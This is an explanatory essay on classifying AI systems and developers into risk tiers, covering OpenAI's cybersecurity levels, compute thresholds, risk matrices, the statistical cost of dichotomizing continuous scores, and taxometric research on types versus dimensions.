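# Types, Tiers and Dimensions in Classifying the Risk and Safety of AI Systems and Developers

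## The question and its terms

Legislators, AI companies and rating organisations sort artificial intelligence (AI) systems and the companies that build them into classes. A system may count as "high-risk" under a statute, a model may reach a "Critical" level in its developer's own policy, and a developer may receive a grade for its safety practices. These classes can determine a company's legal duties or the safeguards it must have in place before release. Yet most of the properties they are based on, such as skill at hacking or the amount of computation used in training, vary by degree. Psychologists and doctors have long argued about when it makes sense to divide such properties into categories, and the same argument now applies to AI.

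Two of OpenAI's coding models show the difficulty. The company's policy on severe risks, the Preparedness Framework, rates a model "High" for cybersecurity if it removes existing bottlenecks to scaling up cyberattacks. In December 2025 OpenAI judged that GPT-5.2-Codex fell short of that level, according to its *Addendum to GPT-5.2 System Card* (2025), a supplement to the company's report on GPT-5.2's tests and safeguards. Seven weeks later OpenAI treated the successor, GPT-5.3-Codex, as High, its first model to get that label in cybersecurity.

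The scores appear in OpenAI's *GPT-5.3-Codex System Card* (2026). GPT-5.2-Codex and GPT-5.3-Codex did equally well on professional "capture-the-flag" puzzles, in which a model has to break into software to retrieve a hidden string. On CVE-Bench, a test of finding and exploiting flaws in web applications, they scored 87% and 90%. The gap was wider on the third test, Cyber Range, which simulates attacks on a whole network. GPT-5.2-Codex passed 8 of its 15 scenarios and GPT-5.3-Codex passed 12. Outside testing makes the boundary of the High class even less clear. The security firm Irregular gave GPT-5.3-Codex three groups of hacking challenges, and GPT-5.2-Thinking, which OpenAI had not classed as High, equalled or beat it on all three (100% against 86%, 80% against 72%, and 53% each). Irregular ran the older model with different supporting software, so the comparison is loose.

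The opposite case arose in July 2026, when OpenAI placed all three models of its GPT-5.6 family, the flagship Sol and the cheaper Terra and Luna, at the same High level. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) calls them "a meaningful step up in cybersecurity capability". Sol found bugs and some building blocks of exploits in the Chromium and Firefox browsers, though OpenAI reports that it did not produce a complete working exploit unaided. GPT-5.3-Codex, which has the same label, had solved none of the challenges in Irregular's hardest multi-stage test. No OpenAI model reached the next level, Critical, until September 2026, as InfoQ's *GPT-6 Astra Is the First Model OpenAI Classifies as Critical for Cybersecurity* (2026) reports.

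### Types, dimensions and the words for cutting them

A *type* is a class whose members differ in kind from non-members, so the boundary exists before anyone draws it. Psychometricians, who study psychological measurement, call this a taxon. Blood group A is a type because a laboratory discovers who has it rather than deciding where the group ends. A *dimension* is a property that varies by degree and on which every case has a position. Blood pressure is a dimension because everybody has one, and readings run from low to high without a natural gap.

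A *cut-off* is the value on a dimension at which a case passes from one category to the next. American cardiologists diagnose high blood pressure from a systolic reading of 130, while European guidelines set the cut-off at 140, so the same patient with a reading of 135 would be diagnosed under the American standard but not the European one. A *tier* is one of a ranked set of categories that carry rules or safeguards. Boxing's weight classes are tiers because they divide a continuous range of weights into ranked categories that determine who may fight whom. A tier can match a type, but it doesn't have to.

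Anyone who classifies cases on several dimensions must decide whether to merge them. A *profile* gives a case's positions side by side, like a school report with a mark for each subject, and a *composite score* weights and adds them into one number, like a grade average. The research group Epoch AI publishes a composite for AI models, the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines results from many tests. For each test, Epoch fits an S-shaped curve that relates the index to the expected score, and it uses a model's results on tests of differing difficulty to place the model on a common scale. Epoch set the scale's arbitrary units by putting Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150. It also calculates the index by subject, and a model can score 160 in mathematics and 155 overall. Epoch warns that a highly specialised model may get a low general score despite being very capable in its own field.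 This matters for safety because a model with a mediocre general score could still be excellent at hacking.

OpenAI uses a different method to turn a profile into a tier. It matches its three cybersecurity tests to three skills that it found in every severe past attack it studied, and a model has to meet the threshold on each test. Strong puzzle-solving therefore can't make up for poor consistency, as it could if the scores were averaged. GPT-5.2-Codex stayed below High because of its consistency result.

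A *proxy* is something easy to measure that stands in for what matters. Voting laws use age as a proxy for maturity. Age is simple to check and hard to dispute, but it is an inaccurate measure of maturity for some people both above and below the voting age.

*Reliability* is the share of the variation in a set of scores that is not measurement error:

reliability = true variance ÷ (true variance + error variance)

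If a group of people step on a bathroom scale, and real differences in weight contribute a variance of 95 while random error in the scale adds 5, reliability is 95/100, or 0.95. Nobody observes the true weights, so the usual way to estimate reliability is to weigh everyone twice and see how closely the two sets of readings agree. Reliability matters most for cases near a cut-off, where a small error can change the category.

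AI test results can be quite imprecise. In Cyber Range, a model passes a scenario if it succeeds in at least one of 16 trials. Each of the 15 scenarios is worth almost seven percentage points, so one lucky run can raise the total by that much. GPT-5.2-Codex, which OpenAI introduced as its most cyber-capable model yet, passed eight scenarios, one fewer than the older GPT-5.1-Codex-Max. Ziosi, Plueckebaum and colleagues (2026) write in *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* that small differences in how a prompt is worded or a test is run can also change the results.

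Repeating a measurement does not catch every error, however. On one of OpenAI's biology tests, GPT-5.2-Thinking declined or deflected 30% of the questions, compared with 0.1% for GPT-5.2-Codex. These refusals lowered GPT-5.2-Thinking's score. A second run would probably have produced a similarly low score, so the result would have looked reliable while understating the model's knowledge. For this reason, OpenAI counts such refusals as correct answers when it decides whether a model has crossed a threshold.

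### Three questions that debates run together

Disputes over AI tiers tend to mix questions about what exists, how to describe it and what to do about it, and each question needs its own evidence.

The question about existence is whether the population falls into types, with some models differing in kind from the rest and few or none in between. OpenAI's definitions suggest two different answers, because they describe High capabilities by degree and Critical capabilities by kind. *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025), from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, quotes OpenAI as saying that High capabilities "significantly increase existing risk vectors for severe harm", while Critical capabilities bring "a qualitatively new threat vector". Whether models themselves show a break at that point is an empirical question that a definition cannot settle, since a gradual gain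 in skill could make a new kind of attack possible.

The question about description is which way of reporting a case keeps the most information. One test is what a reader could reconstruct from the report. A reader who has GPT-5.3-Codex's result on each of the fifteen Cyber Range scenarios can work out that it passed 80% of them. The total alone does not show which three it failed, and OpenAI reports that these included the hardest ones on evading defences. A reader who has only the word "High" cannot work out even the total. Each shorter description loses information but is easier to remember and to write into a rule.

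The question about action is which rule should trigger a response. The answer depends on costs and consequences as well as on facts about models. Suppose a set of safeguards costs 5 units and halves the probability *p* of an incident that would do 1,000 units of damage. The expected saving is 0.5 × *p* × 1,000, or 500*p*, which exceeds the cost when *p* is above 1%. If *p* rises smoothly with a model's capability, it crosses 1% at some capability score, and that score is a sensible cut-off. This reasoning does not depend on a gap between safe and dangerous models. If engineers halved the cost of the safeguards, the threshold would drop to 0.5%, and some unchanged models would move into the category that calls for safeguards.

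Neither a "yes" nor a "no" to the question about types therefore settles the question about action. Doctors treat high blood pressure even though no natural boundary separates people who have it from people who don't, because a patient either gets a prescription or does not. Blood groups are real types and determine who can give blood to whom, but a licensing office does not need them to decide who may drive.

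OpenAI's decision on GPT-5.3-Codex shows how these questions can be confused. Fortune (2026) quotes the company's chief executive, Sam Altman, describing it as "our first model that hits 'high' for cybersecurity", which reads as a finding about the model. In the system card, however, OpenAI says it had no "definitive evidence" that the model reached the threshold and applied the safeguards because it could not rule the possibility out. OpenAI regards strong results on all three tests as necessary for High but not sufficient to prove it. Irregular's *Model Evaluation* accordingly describes the label as "a conservative deployment posture". Here "High" records a decision made under uncertainty, and a reader who takes it for a measurement will overestimate how much OpenAI knew.

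A company can also treat models in the same tier differently. OpenAI decided from their shared tier that Sol, Terra and Luna needed safeguards, and used each model's "capability profile" to help choose them. Sol and Terra, for example, run with classifiers that monitor each model's internal activity and can stop an unsafe answer while it is being produced.

### What the main schemes sort

Four kinds of classification now apply to AI, and they do not all sort the same objects.

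The European Union's AI Act sorts AI systems, largely by intended use, into prohibited practices, high-risk systems, systems with transparency duties, and a remainder that it leaves unregulated. The European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a briefing on the law's timetable, explains that the law handles general-purpose models separately, according to their capabilities.

Training-compute thresholds sort models by the number of arithmetic operations used to train them, counted in floating-point operations (FLOP). *Explaining frontier model* (Rijo, 2026) gives the European threshold as 10^25 FLOP and the California and New York thresholds as 10^26.

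Company capability levels sort models by what they could do or help someone do, such as helping a novice make a known biological weapon. Each level calls for a matching set of safeguards. In December 2025, METR found such capability thresholds in nine of the twelve company policies it reviewed.

Developer grades sort companies, by how well their safety practices satisfy outside reviewers.

The schemes classify different objects, so their results can differ without any of them being wrong. For example, a small model that ranks job applicants may fall under the AI Act's high-risk rules despite being far below every compute threshold, and a very large model can exceed every threshold but have mostly harmless uses. Ziosi and colleagues treat classification schemes as heuristics, which speed up decisions about what to check but mislead if the categories are poor or if companies adjust their products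 to fall into a category with lighter requirements.

### Risk and the things that stand in for it

In safety engineering, risk combines how likely a harm is with how severe it would be. The simplest version multiplies the two, so a 1-in-1,000 chance of losing 10,000 units and a 1-in-10 chance of losing 100 units both come to 10. Some industries set cut-offs directly on such a scale. According to Ziosi and colleagues, American aviation rules allow failures that would prevent safe flight and landing no more than once in a billion flight-hours. British nuclear regulators regard a risk of death above 1 in 10,000 per plant-year as unacceptable and one below 1 in a million as broadly acceptable. These cut-offs divide a continuous quantity and don't imply that power stations on either side differ in kind.

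Most AI tiers are based on capability rather than on risk itself. Ziosi and colleagues write that company thresholds use capability "as a proxy for risk", which captures the possibility of harm but often neglects the circumstances. Two identical copies of a model have the same capabilities, but they can pose very different risks if anyone can download and alter one while a company runs the other behind monitoring and identity checks. Some harms, such as violations of fundamental rights, may not show up in a capability test. Companies still have a reason to rely on the proxy, because for several of the gravest risks, including loss of human control over an AI system, there is no record of past accidents from which to estimate a likelihood.

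Training compute is a proxy for capability, which is itself a proxy for risk, so errors can enter at both steps. A recent dispute over a similar measure gives an idea of how large they can be. In November 2026 OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, proposed that companies adopt common limits based on pretraining loss and other measurements. Pretraining loss reflects how well a model predicts text after the first stage of training, and lower is better. Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, replied for Anthropic that loss is an excellent research tool but has drawbacks as the basis for a limit, partly because it doesn't reflect what models learn in the later stage of reinforcement learning, such as solving problems and writing code.

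The figures from Kaplan's reply, as given in oaoage's *Anthropic の研究* (2026), a Japanese news report, support his point. OpenAI's GPT-4o and o1 had almost the same loss, about 0.904, but scored 127 and 142.5 on a general capability index. GPT-4.5 had a lower loss than o3 (0.876 against 0.902) but also a lower capability score (137 against 149). A limit set at a loss of 0.89 would have stopped GPT-4.5 but allowed the more capable o3.

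## What is lost when a scale is cut into categories

Replacing a score with a label such as "High" discards the differences in score between cases that share the label. Suppose researchers want to know whether models that score higher on a hacking test do more damage when attackers use them. If the researchers record only whether each model scored in the upper or lower half, that label will predict the damage less well than the scores themselves, by an amount statisticians have worked out.

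### The arithmetic of a split

The correlation, *r*, is the usual measure of how well a score predicts an outcome. It is 0 when the two have no straight-line relationship and 1 when all the cases lie exactly on a rising line. Its square, the explained variance, is the share of the variation in the outcome that the score accounts for, so a score with a correlation of 0.40 accounts for 16% of the variation.

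The calculation is simplest when the scores follow the bell-shaped normal distribution and the outcome rises with them in a straight line. Set the average score to 0 and count in standard deviations, so that the variance is 1. Cases in the upper half then score 0.798 on average, and cases in the lower half −0.798. Someone who knows only which half a case is in can do no better than guess the average of that half. Those guesses have a variance of 0.798², or 0.637. The other 0.363 is variation within the halves, and the split discards it. The label therefore keeps 64% of the explained variance, and the correlation shrinks by the square root of that share:

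correlation after the split = 0.798 × *r*

explained variance after the split = 0.637 × *r*²

Cohen (1983), in *The Cost of Dichotomization*, gives the multiplier for a cut-off at any point:

multiplier = *h* ÷ √(*p*(1 − *p*))

Here *p* is the share of cases on one side of the cut-off and *h* is the height of the bell curve there. At the median, *h* is 0.399 and *p* is 0.5, which gives 0.798. As the cut-off moves away from the median, *h* falls faster than the square root in the denominator, so the multiplier shrinks. The reasoning about averages also applies to three or more categories, as long as each case receives the average score of its category.

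| Categories | Correlation multiplied by | Explained variance kept |
|---|---|---|
| Two, cut at the median | 0.80 | 64% |
| Two, cut 0.5 standard deviations above the mean | 0.76 | 58% |
| Two, cut 1 standard deviation above the mean | 0.66 | 44% |
| Two, cut 1.5 standard deviations above the mean | 0.52 | 27% |
| Three of equal size | 0.89 | 79% |
| Four of equal size | 0.93 | 86% |
| Five of equal size | 0.95 | 90% |

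The position of the cut-off matters for AI because safety tiers often single out the most capable models. A cut-off 1.5 standard deviations above the mean separates the top 7% of cases from the rest, and the resulting label keeps only about a quarter of the variance that the full scale explains. Adding categories recovers much of the lost variance at first, then less and less.

Cohen also expresses the loss as the number of extra cases researchers need. To have an 80% chance of detecting a correlation of 0.30, they need 84 cases if they use the full scores and 133 if they split them at the mean. Splitting them one standard deviation from the mean requires about 130% more cases than using the full scores. Researchers who study AI models can't easily add cases, because they have only as many models as developers have built.

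These figures depend on the scores being normally distributed. Cohen thought the multipliers might be 1% to 15% higher in real data, but they can also be lower. *Dichotomizing continuous predictors in multiple regression* (Royston, Altman and Sauerbrei, 2006), a critique of the practice in medical research, reports that an analysis with a median split is about 65% as efficient as one with the full scores when the scores are normally distributed, but only 48% as efficient when they follow an exponential distribution, bunched at the low end with a long tail.

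Splitting the outcome as well, for example into "serious incident" and "no serious incident", lowers the correlation further. Cohen assumed that the multiplier applied twice. *On the Practice of Dichotomization of Quantitative Variables* (MacCallum, Zhang and colleagues, 2002) gives the correct formula for two splits at the mean, (2/π) × arcsin(*r*), which turns a correlation of 0.40 into 0.26. The correction hardly matters for weak relationships, but a correlation of 0.90 falls to 0.71 rather than the 0.57 implied by Cohen's method.

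In simulations by MacCallum and colleagues, splitting a measure at its median lowered its reliability from 0.80 to between 0.50 and 0.60, depending on how they defined the true value behind the label. This contradicts some researchers' argument that two categories are more reliable than a score because a crude test can at least tell high from low. With a true correlation of 0.30 and samples of 50, splitting raised the correlation in 24% of 10,000 simulated samples, but only by chance, so the stronger results that other researchers got after splitting are weak evidence in its favor.

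### False effects and cut-offs chosen to fit the data

Splitting two related scores can create an effect that does not exist. This is worse than weakening a real relationship, where the direction of the error is at least known. MacCallum and colleagues demonstrated the problem with a set of 100 artificial cases. To put their numbers in terms of AI, suppose the outcome is damage and the two scores measure hacking skill and general coding skill. Hacking correlates 0.70 with damage, coding correlates 0.35 with it, and the two skills correlate 0.50 with each other. Since 0.70 × 0.50 is exactly 0.35, coding predicts damage only because good coders tend to be good hackers. A regression on the full scores, which estimates the effect of each skill while holding the other constant, correctly gives coding an effect of zero.

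MacCallum and colleagues then split both scores at the median and ran the analysis again. Coding now had a statistically significant effect of its own (p = 0.02), while the explained variance fell from 50% to 40%. Coding appeared to matter because the label "good hacker" covers a wide range of skill, and within that group, the models that are also good coders tend to be the better hackers. The label hides this difference in hacking, so the analysis attributes it to coding. More data would not fix this, since coding would still have a standardised effect of about 0.10 in an unlimited sample with these correlations.

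Splitting a scale into categories can make an irrelevant variable appear to have an effect, and more data can make this false finding more likely. Austin and Brunner (2004), in *Inflation of the type I error rate when a continuous confounding variable is categorized*, simulated studies in which a yes-or-no outcome depended on one variable and a correlated variable had no effect. A sound test would wrongly report an effect for the irrelevant variable only 5% of the time. When they split the variable that mattered into two groups, used 5,000 cases and set the correlation at 0.3 or more, the rate approached 100%. With five groups, it still exceeded 20% once the correlation reached 0.5. A regulator who had only tier labels for one capability could therefore wrongly conclude that a second, related capability added to the danger.

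Researchers with no reason to choose a particular cut-off sometimes try every possible one and keep the one that gives the most impressive difference between the groups. Royston and colleagues report that this search produces a false positive 25% to 50% of the time. It also exaggerates the difference between the groups, because the chosen cut-off stands out partly by chance.

Their example comes from a trial with 207 patients who had primary biliary cirrhosis, a liver disease. The best age for dividing patients into "young" and "old" was 45 when the analysts looked at age alone and 65 when they took other risk factors into account. An age of 52 did almost as well as 65. The analysts then split the patients randomly in half 50 times and searched for the best cut-off in each half. In 41 of the 50 runs, one half gave a cut-off of around 52 and the other around 65. In those runs, a 60-year-old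 patient would have counted as old in one half and young in the other.

A policymaker could make the same mistake with AI by searching past models for the benchmark score that best separates those involved in incidents from the rest. With few models and fewer incidents, the result would be at least as unstable as it was for age. Royston and colleagues recommend keeping every measurement on its full scale, combining the measurements into one risk score, and dividing only that final score into categories. In the liver trial, a statistical model built this way explained 61% of the variation in survival, compared with 47% for one that split age and bilirubin (a substance in the blood that signals liver damage) at their medians. The final score still gave doctors four usable groups, whose chances of surviving three years ranged from about 25% to 90%.

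### Cases close to the line

The losses so far concern whole populations. For a single model, the main danger is that a test error puts it on the wrong side. Let *d* be the distance from the cut-off to the model's true score, and let *σ* be the standard deviation of the test error. If the errors follow a normal distribution, then for a model that truly lies above the cut-off:

chance of a result below the cut-off = Φ(−*d* ÷ *σ*)

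where Φ(*z*) is the share of a standard normal distribution that lies below *z*. Take a model whose true score is 0.1 above the cut-off on a test with an error of 0.3. The ratio is −0.33, and the chance of a result below the cut-off is 37%. If the true score is 0.6 above, the ratio is −2 and the chance is only 2.3%. Two laboratories that tested the closer model independently would disagree about its category 47% of the time.

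Averaging repeated tests reduces random error, but slowly. Four independent runs halve it to 0.15, which lowers the 37% to 25%. Getting that percentage below 5% takes 25 runs.

The share of cases that end up on the wrong side of the cut-off depends on the test's reliability. If scores are normally distributed and the cut-off is at the median, the share is 7% for a test with a reliability of 0.95, like the bathroom scale, and 15% for one with a reliability of 0.80. Nearly all of these cases are close to the cut-off, but the label doesn't show which ones they are. Someone who has the score and its margin of error can see when a result is too close to the cut-off to classify confidently.

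A rule that requires passing several tests is more likely than a single test to put a borderline model in the lower category. Suppose a model's true score is 0.1 above the cut-off on each of three tests, and each test has an independent standard error of 0.3. The model has a 63% chance of passing each test but only a 25% chance of passing all three and being placed in the higher category. OpenAI's cybersecurity rule also requires passing several tests, but the company errs on the side of High, which offsets some of the bias.

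### Risk matrices

Many organisations divide likelihood and severity into categories and combine them in a grid called a risk matrix, with likelihood along one side and severity along the other. Each cell has a colour, usually from green for low risk to red for high. An assessor chooses the row and column that fit a hazard and reads off the colour. *Problems with Risk Matrices Using Ordinal Scales* (2021) lists the attractions: matrices are simple, everyone understands traffic-light colours, and an assessor can fill one in with little or no data.

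The numbers inside the cells can be arbitrary. Wall (2011), in *The Trouble With Risk Matrices*, describes a US Army example that scores likelihood from 1 to 5 and severity from 1 to 4, then weights the scores by 0.4 and 0.6. A catastrophe that will "almost never" happen and a highly likely marginal loss both get 2.8. Wall could find no stated reason for either the numbering or the weights.

The best-known criticism is *What's Wrong with Risk Matrices?* (2008) by the risk analyst Tony Cox. He defined risk as likelihood multiplied by severity and asked how well a matrix's colours could match that product. He began by requiring only that every hazard in a red cell carry more risk than every hazard in a green one. This means that a red cell can't share an edge with a green cell. Hazards of equal risk lie on a downward-sloping curve, because a more severe hazard must be less likely to give the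 same product, but the edges of cells are horizontal or vertical. If a red and a green cell shared an edge, the equal-risk curve through its middle would run into both cells, and some hazards in the green cell would carry more risk than some in the red. Eight to Late's *Cox's risk matrix theorem and its implications for project risk management* (2009), a blog post for project managers, goes through Cox's proofs.

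Cox added two conditions. A hazard whose likelihood and severity rise gradually should pass through an intermediate colour on its way from green to red, and equal risks should get the same colour as far as the extreme categories allow. Only one colouring of a three-by-three grid meets all the conditions. The left column and bottom row are green, the top right cell is red, and the other three cells are yellow.

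Even this matrix puts some hazards in the wrong order. If likelihood and severity both run from 0 to 1, with cuts at one third and two thirds, a hazard with a likelihood of 0.95 and a severity of 0.32 has a risk of 0.30 and is green. A hazard with 0.35 on both scales has a risk of only 0.12 but is yellow. Matrices in use are often worse. According to JPT, a magazine of the Society of Petroleum Engineers, most of the papers in one review of risk matrices coloured the cells inconsistently, and some red cells stood for less risk than yellow ones.

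Risk matrices fail most seriously when severe hazards are rare and mild ones common. *Can Public Health Risk Assessment Using Risk Matrices Be Misleading?* (Vatanpour, Hrudey and Dinu, 2015) explains Cox's example of a matrix with two rows and two columns, in which likelihood falls as severity rises. Suppose that the two always add up to 0.75 and that each scale is cut at 0.5. A hazard with a severity of 0.10 and a likelihood of 0.65 is high on one scale, so it counts as medium risk, although the product is only 0.065. A hazard with a severity of 0.35 and a likelihood of 0.40 is low on both scales, so it counts as low risk, although its product is 0.14. Under these assumptions, every "medium" hazard carries less risk than every "low" one, so an assessor who used the matrix to compare them would always be wrong, which is worse than the half they would get right by tossing a coin.

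In a passage that the publisher Wolters Kluwer reproduces, Cox calls matrices "very useful" when likelihood and severity rise together, but he suspects that the opposite pattern is common. Vatanpour and colleagues also think it is common, because safety work concentrates on making the worst events rare.

Vatanpour and colleagues also tested the criticism on real hazards, twelve infections that patients in Canada could catch from blood transfusions. Severity and likelihood had a strong negative correlation of −0.81, the condition Cox had warned about. Even so, every infection the matrix rated medium had a larger risk than every infection it rated low. The low category was very broad, and its largest risk was about a thousand times its smallest. A reversal appeared only when the researchers added four invented hazards to fill gaps in their data. Two of these were rated medium, with estimated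 risks of 0.21 and 0.50, while a real virus rated low had an estimated risk of 10. They concluded that organisations should keep matrices but use them to inform decisions, not drive them. Twelve infections, none of them in the high category, are too few to show how often such reversals happen in practice.

*Warnings based on risk matrices*, a more recent proposal by Taggart and Wilke (2025) of Australia's Bureau of Meteorology, keeps the coloured warning levels but derives them from forecasts that give a probability for each level of severity. Forecasters can then check afterwards how good the warnings were. This is close to the advice of Royston and colleagues, because the detailed information is kept until the last step.

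OpenAI's three-test rule makes its cuts earlier, turning each test score into a pass or a fail before combining the results. The company could still require a pass on every test and also record how far the model is above or below the threshold on its weakest one. Readers could then tell a model that narrowly missed High from one that missed it by a wide margin.

### When a cut costs little

Cutting a scale into categories loses almost no information when the cases already form separate clusters. If two equally large groups lie six standard deviations apart, measured by the spread within each group, a cut between them keeps about 90% of the variance and misplaces roughly one case in 700. MacCallum and colleagues accept splitting in such cases only if researchers first show that the groups exist, using methods designed to find them. A real type should also reappear when researchers measure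 the same cases again. MacCallum and colleagues give smoking as a simpler example. Many people smoke no cigarettes a day and the rest smoke varying numbers, so "smoker" and "non-smoker" are natural categories, though the labels hide the difference between two cigarettes and forty.

A cut also does little harm if the outcome jumps at the cut-off. Rain makes a road wet if the surface is at 2°C and icy if it is at −2°C, so a driver who knows only whether the road is below freezing knows most of what matters. But the cut-off has to be at the jump, and someone has to show that the jump exists. Royston and colleagues plotted the risk of death against bilirubin in the liver patients and found that it rose smoothly past the cut-off their search had picked.

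The commonest justification has nothing to do with the shape of the data. Often somebody has to make a single yes-or-no decision, such as whether to apply a set of safeguards before releasing a model. The best cut-off then depends on the costs of the two possible errors. Let *p* be the probability, given the model's score, that it will lead to an incident if nobody applies the safeguards. Needless safeguards cost *a*. Leaving them off a model that goes on to cause an incident costs *b*, over and above what the safeguards would have cost. The expected cost of needless safeguards is (1 − *p*) × *a*, and the expected cost of leaving them off is *p* × *b*. Applying them is the better choice when *p* × *b* is larger than (1 − *p*) × *a*, which works out as:

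*p* > *a* ÷ (*a* + *b*)

In the earlier example, *a* is 5 units. The safeguards would have prevented half of the 1,000 units of damage on average, so *b* is 500 − 5, or 495. The cut-off is 5 ÷ (5 + 495), or 1%, as before.

Turning this probability into a test score requires an estimate of how risk rises with capability. Suppose the probability of an incident is 0.01% at a score of 0 and grows tenfold with every point. It reaches the critical 1% at a score of 2, so that is the cut-off. If an incident would do ten times as much damage, the critical probability drops to 0.1% and the cut-off to 1.

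Test error lowers the best cut-off slightly. With an error of 0.3, a model that scores 2 may have a true score of 1.7, where the risk is about 0.5%, or 2.3, where it is about 2%. The average of those risks is more than 1% because risk rises faster at higher scores. If all true scores in this range are equally common, averaging over all possible errors makes the risk at a measured score of 2 about 27% higher than it would be without test error, so the best cut-off is about 1.9. A company can calculate a safety margin this way instead of guessing.

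Mistakes close to a well-placed cut-off are frequent but do little harm. A model with a true score of 2.1 has a 37% chance of scoring below 2 and going without safeguards. Those safeguards would have saved 6.2 units and cost 5, so the mistake loses 1.2. At a true score of 2.6, the same mistake loses 14 units but happens only 2.3% of the time. The expected losses are 0.45 and 0.32 units, both small compared with the cost of the safeguards. This holds only while the cut-off stays at the point where the costs balance. Legislators may have good legal reasons to put the cut-off somewhere else, or may attach much heavier duties to it, and then the 37% chance of error becomes a serious problem.

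People who agree on the facts can still disagree about which costs count as losses. Wall illustrates this with a simulation of earthquake damage over 20 years. On his figures, someone who counts any total cost above 20 as a loss should treat the risk as significant and look for ways to reduce it. Someone with the same attitude to losses who counts only a total cost above 28 as a loss should not, although the earthquakes and the damage are identical.

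A cut-off calculated this way serves only the decision it was made for. Suppose the company can also buy a stricter measure that saves as much as the original safeguards but costs 50 units. That measure becomes worthwhile when the probability of an incident reaches 10%, at a score of about 3. The company now has two cut-offs and three tiers. If it had recorded only whether each model scored above or below 2, it would have to retest its models to find out which ones need the stricter measure.

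## Psychological studies of whether types exist and last

Dividing cases into types does little harm when the cases already fall into separate groups, but researchers have to show that the groups exist. Psychologists have spent more than forty years looking for such groups among people, on subjects from depression to religious fundamentalism. They have also given people the same test twice to see whether they get the same type both times.

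### How to look for a hidden type

The American psychologist Paul Meehl believed that a small class of people carry a vulnerability to schizophrenia that everyone else lacks. Researchers can't observe this vulnerability directly, only questionnaire answers and other measurements, which vary by degree whether or not people fall into distinct types. Plotting the scores often doesn't show whether there are two types, because two equally large groups with normally distributed scores form a single hump unless their averages are more than two standard deviations apart.

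From the 1960s on, Meehl and his colleagues therefore looked for signs of a type in the relationships between several measurements. *Taxometric Analysis*, a guide for researchers by Ruscio and Wang, explains the main procedures.

One of them, MAXCOV (short for "maximum covariance"), needs at least three measurements, which psychologists call indicators. Suppose the possible type is problem gambling, and the indicators are a person's debts, gambling losses and hours spent gambling. The researcher sorts people by debt and divides them into groups with similar debts. They then calculate the covariance of losses and hours within each group, which measures how strongly the two rise and fall together.

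If problem gamblers are a real type, and losses and hours are unrelated among problem gamblers and among everyone else, the covariance in each group is:

covariance = *q*(1 − *q*) × *D*₁ × *D*₂

Here *q* is the share of problem gamblers in the group, and *D*₁ and *D*₂ are the gaps between the average problem gambler and the average other person in losses and in hours. If both gaps are 2 units, the covariance is only 0.08 among people with few debts, of whom perhaps 2% are problem gamblers. It rises to 0.36 in a group with 10% and to 1 in a group with 50%, then falls as problem gamblers become the majority. The curve has a peak because losses and hours are correlated only in a group that contains both kinds of people. In a mixed group, someone with heavy losses is probably a problem gambler and so probably also spends many hours gambling.

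If gambling problems are a matter of degree, the curve has no peak. Suppose that severity is normally distributed, that each indicator correlates 0.7 with it, and that the indicators are related only through severity. If every indicator has a variance of 1, the covariance of losses and hours is 0.7² × (1 − 0.7²), or 0.25, at every level of debt, so the curve is flat.

Another procedure, MAMBAC ("mean above minus below a cut"), moves a cut-off along one indicator and plots the difference between the average scores above and below it on a second indicator. The curve peaks near the cut-off that best separates the two classes if there is a type, and dips in the middle if there is a dimension. L-Mode combines all the indicators into one score and checks whether its distribution has two peaks or one. Meehl trusted a result only when several procedures agreed.

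Real curves are rarely so clear. Scores for psychological problems tend to bunch at the low end, and this skew can make the curve for a continuous variable look like evidence of a type. For decades, researchers compared their curves by eye with textbook examples based on normally distributed data. Ruscio and Wang point out that this made it easy for researchers to see what they expected.

In 2007 John Ruscio and two colleagues introduced a numerical test, the comparison curve fit index. A computer first generates two large artificial populations. Both reproduce the distributions and correlations of the real data, but one contains two classes and the other only continuous variation. The researcher draws many samples from each population, puts them through the same procedure as the real data, and measures how far the real curve lies from the typical curve of each kind:

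index = distance from dimensional curve ÷ (distance from dimensional curve + distance from type curve)

If the real curve lies 0.06 from the dimensional curve and 0.02 from the type curve, the index is 0.06 ÷ (0.06 + 0.02), or 0.75. Researchers usually take a value above 0.55 as support for a type and one below 0.45 as support for a dimension, and draw no conclusion from values in between. Because the simulated data are as skewed as the real data, skew alone should no longer be mistaken for a type. In a test on 100,000 artificial data sets, the result from averaging the index across several procedures was clear about 95% of the time, and 99.4% of the clear results were correct.

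Ruscio and Wang demonstrated the method on 600 artificial cases, a quarter of which belonged to a type. The three procedures gave indices of 0.93, 0.88 and 0.87, so all three detected the type. But their average estimate of its size was 32% rather than 25%, so a researcher can be right that a type exists and still put its boundary in the wrong place.

### What the searches found

The largest summary of this research is *Dimensions over categories* (Haslam, McGrath and colleagues, 2020), a meta-analysis, which statistically pools earlier results. Haslam and colleagues collected every taxometric article they could find up to January 2020 and concentrated on the 183 that used the index. These contained 317 findings, each a conclusion about one variable in one sample. Of these, 240 favoured a dimension, 53 favoured a type and 24 were ambiguous. Haslam and colleagues round this to five findings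 of a dimension for each finding of a type. The pooled index was 0.40, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.37 to 0.42.

They also sorted the findings into 17 subject areas, and no area as a whole clearly favoured types. The evidence for dimensions was strong in seven, including mood disorders, anxiety disorders and normal personality. The results don't support the common assumption that personality varies by degree while mental illness is something a person either has or lacks. The pooled index was 0.42 for mental disorders and 0.36 for normal variation, a difference that was not statistically significant. Personality disorders looked more continuous than other disorders.

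Another 96 articles did not use the index, and their 185 findings were very different. The same contrast appears in an earlier survey of the field and among studies of personality alone.

| Findings covered | Favoured a type, without the index | Favoured a type, with the index |
|---|---|---|
| All subjects, to April 2011 | 57% | 16% |
| All subjects, to January 2020 | 58% | 17% |
| Personality only, to July 2018 | 65% | 4% |

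The three rows don't confirm one another independently, because the later surveys include most of the earlier articles. Haslam and colleagues report that, after adjusting for differences in subject, studies using the index were 4.88 times more likely to reach a dimensional conclusion. That figure makes sense only as an odds ratio, because the share of findings that did not favour a type just doubled, from 42% to 83%.

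The first row comes from *Categories versus dimensions in personality and psychopathology* (Haslam, Holland and Kuppens, 2011), a review of 177 articles with 311 findings and more than 530,000 participants. As reported, 38.9% of the findings supported a type. After adjusting for weaker methods, including the lack of an index, the reviewers estimated the true share at 14%.

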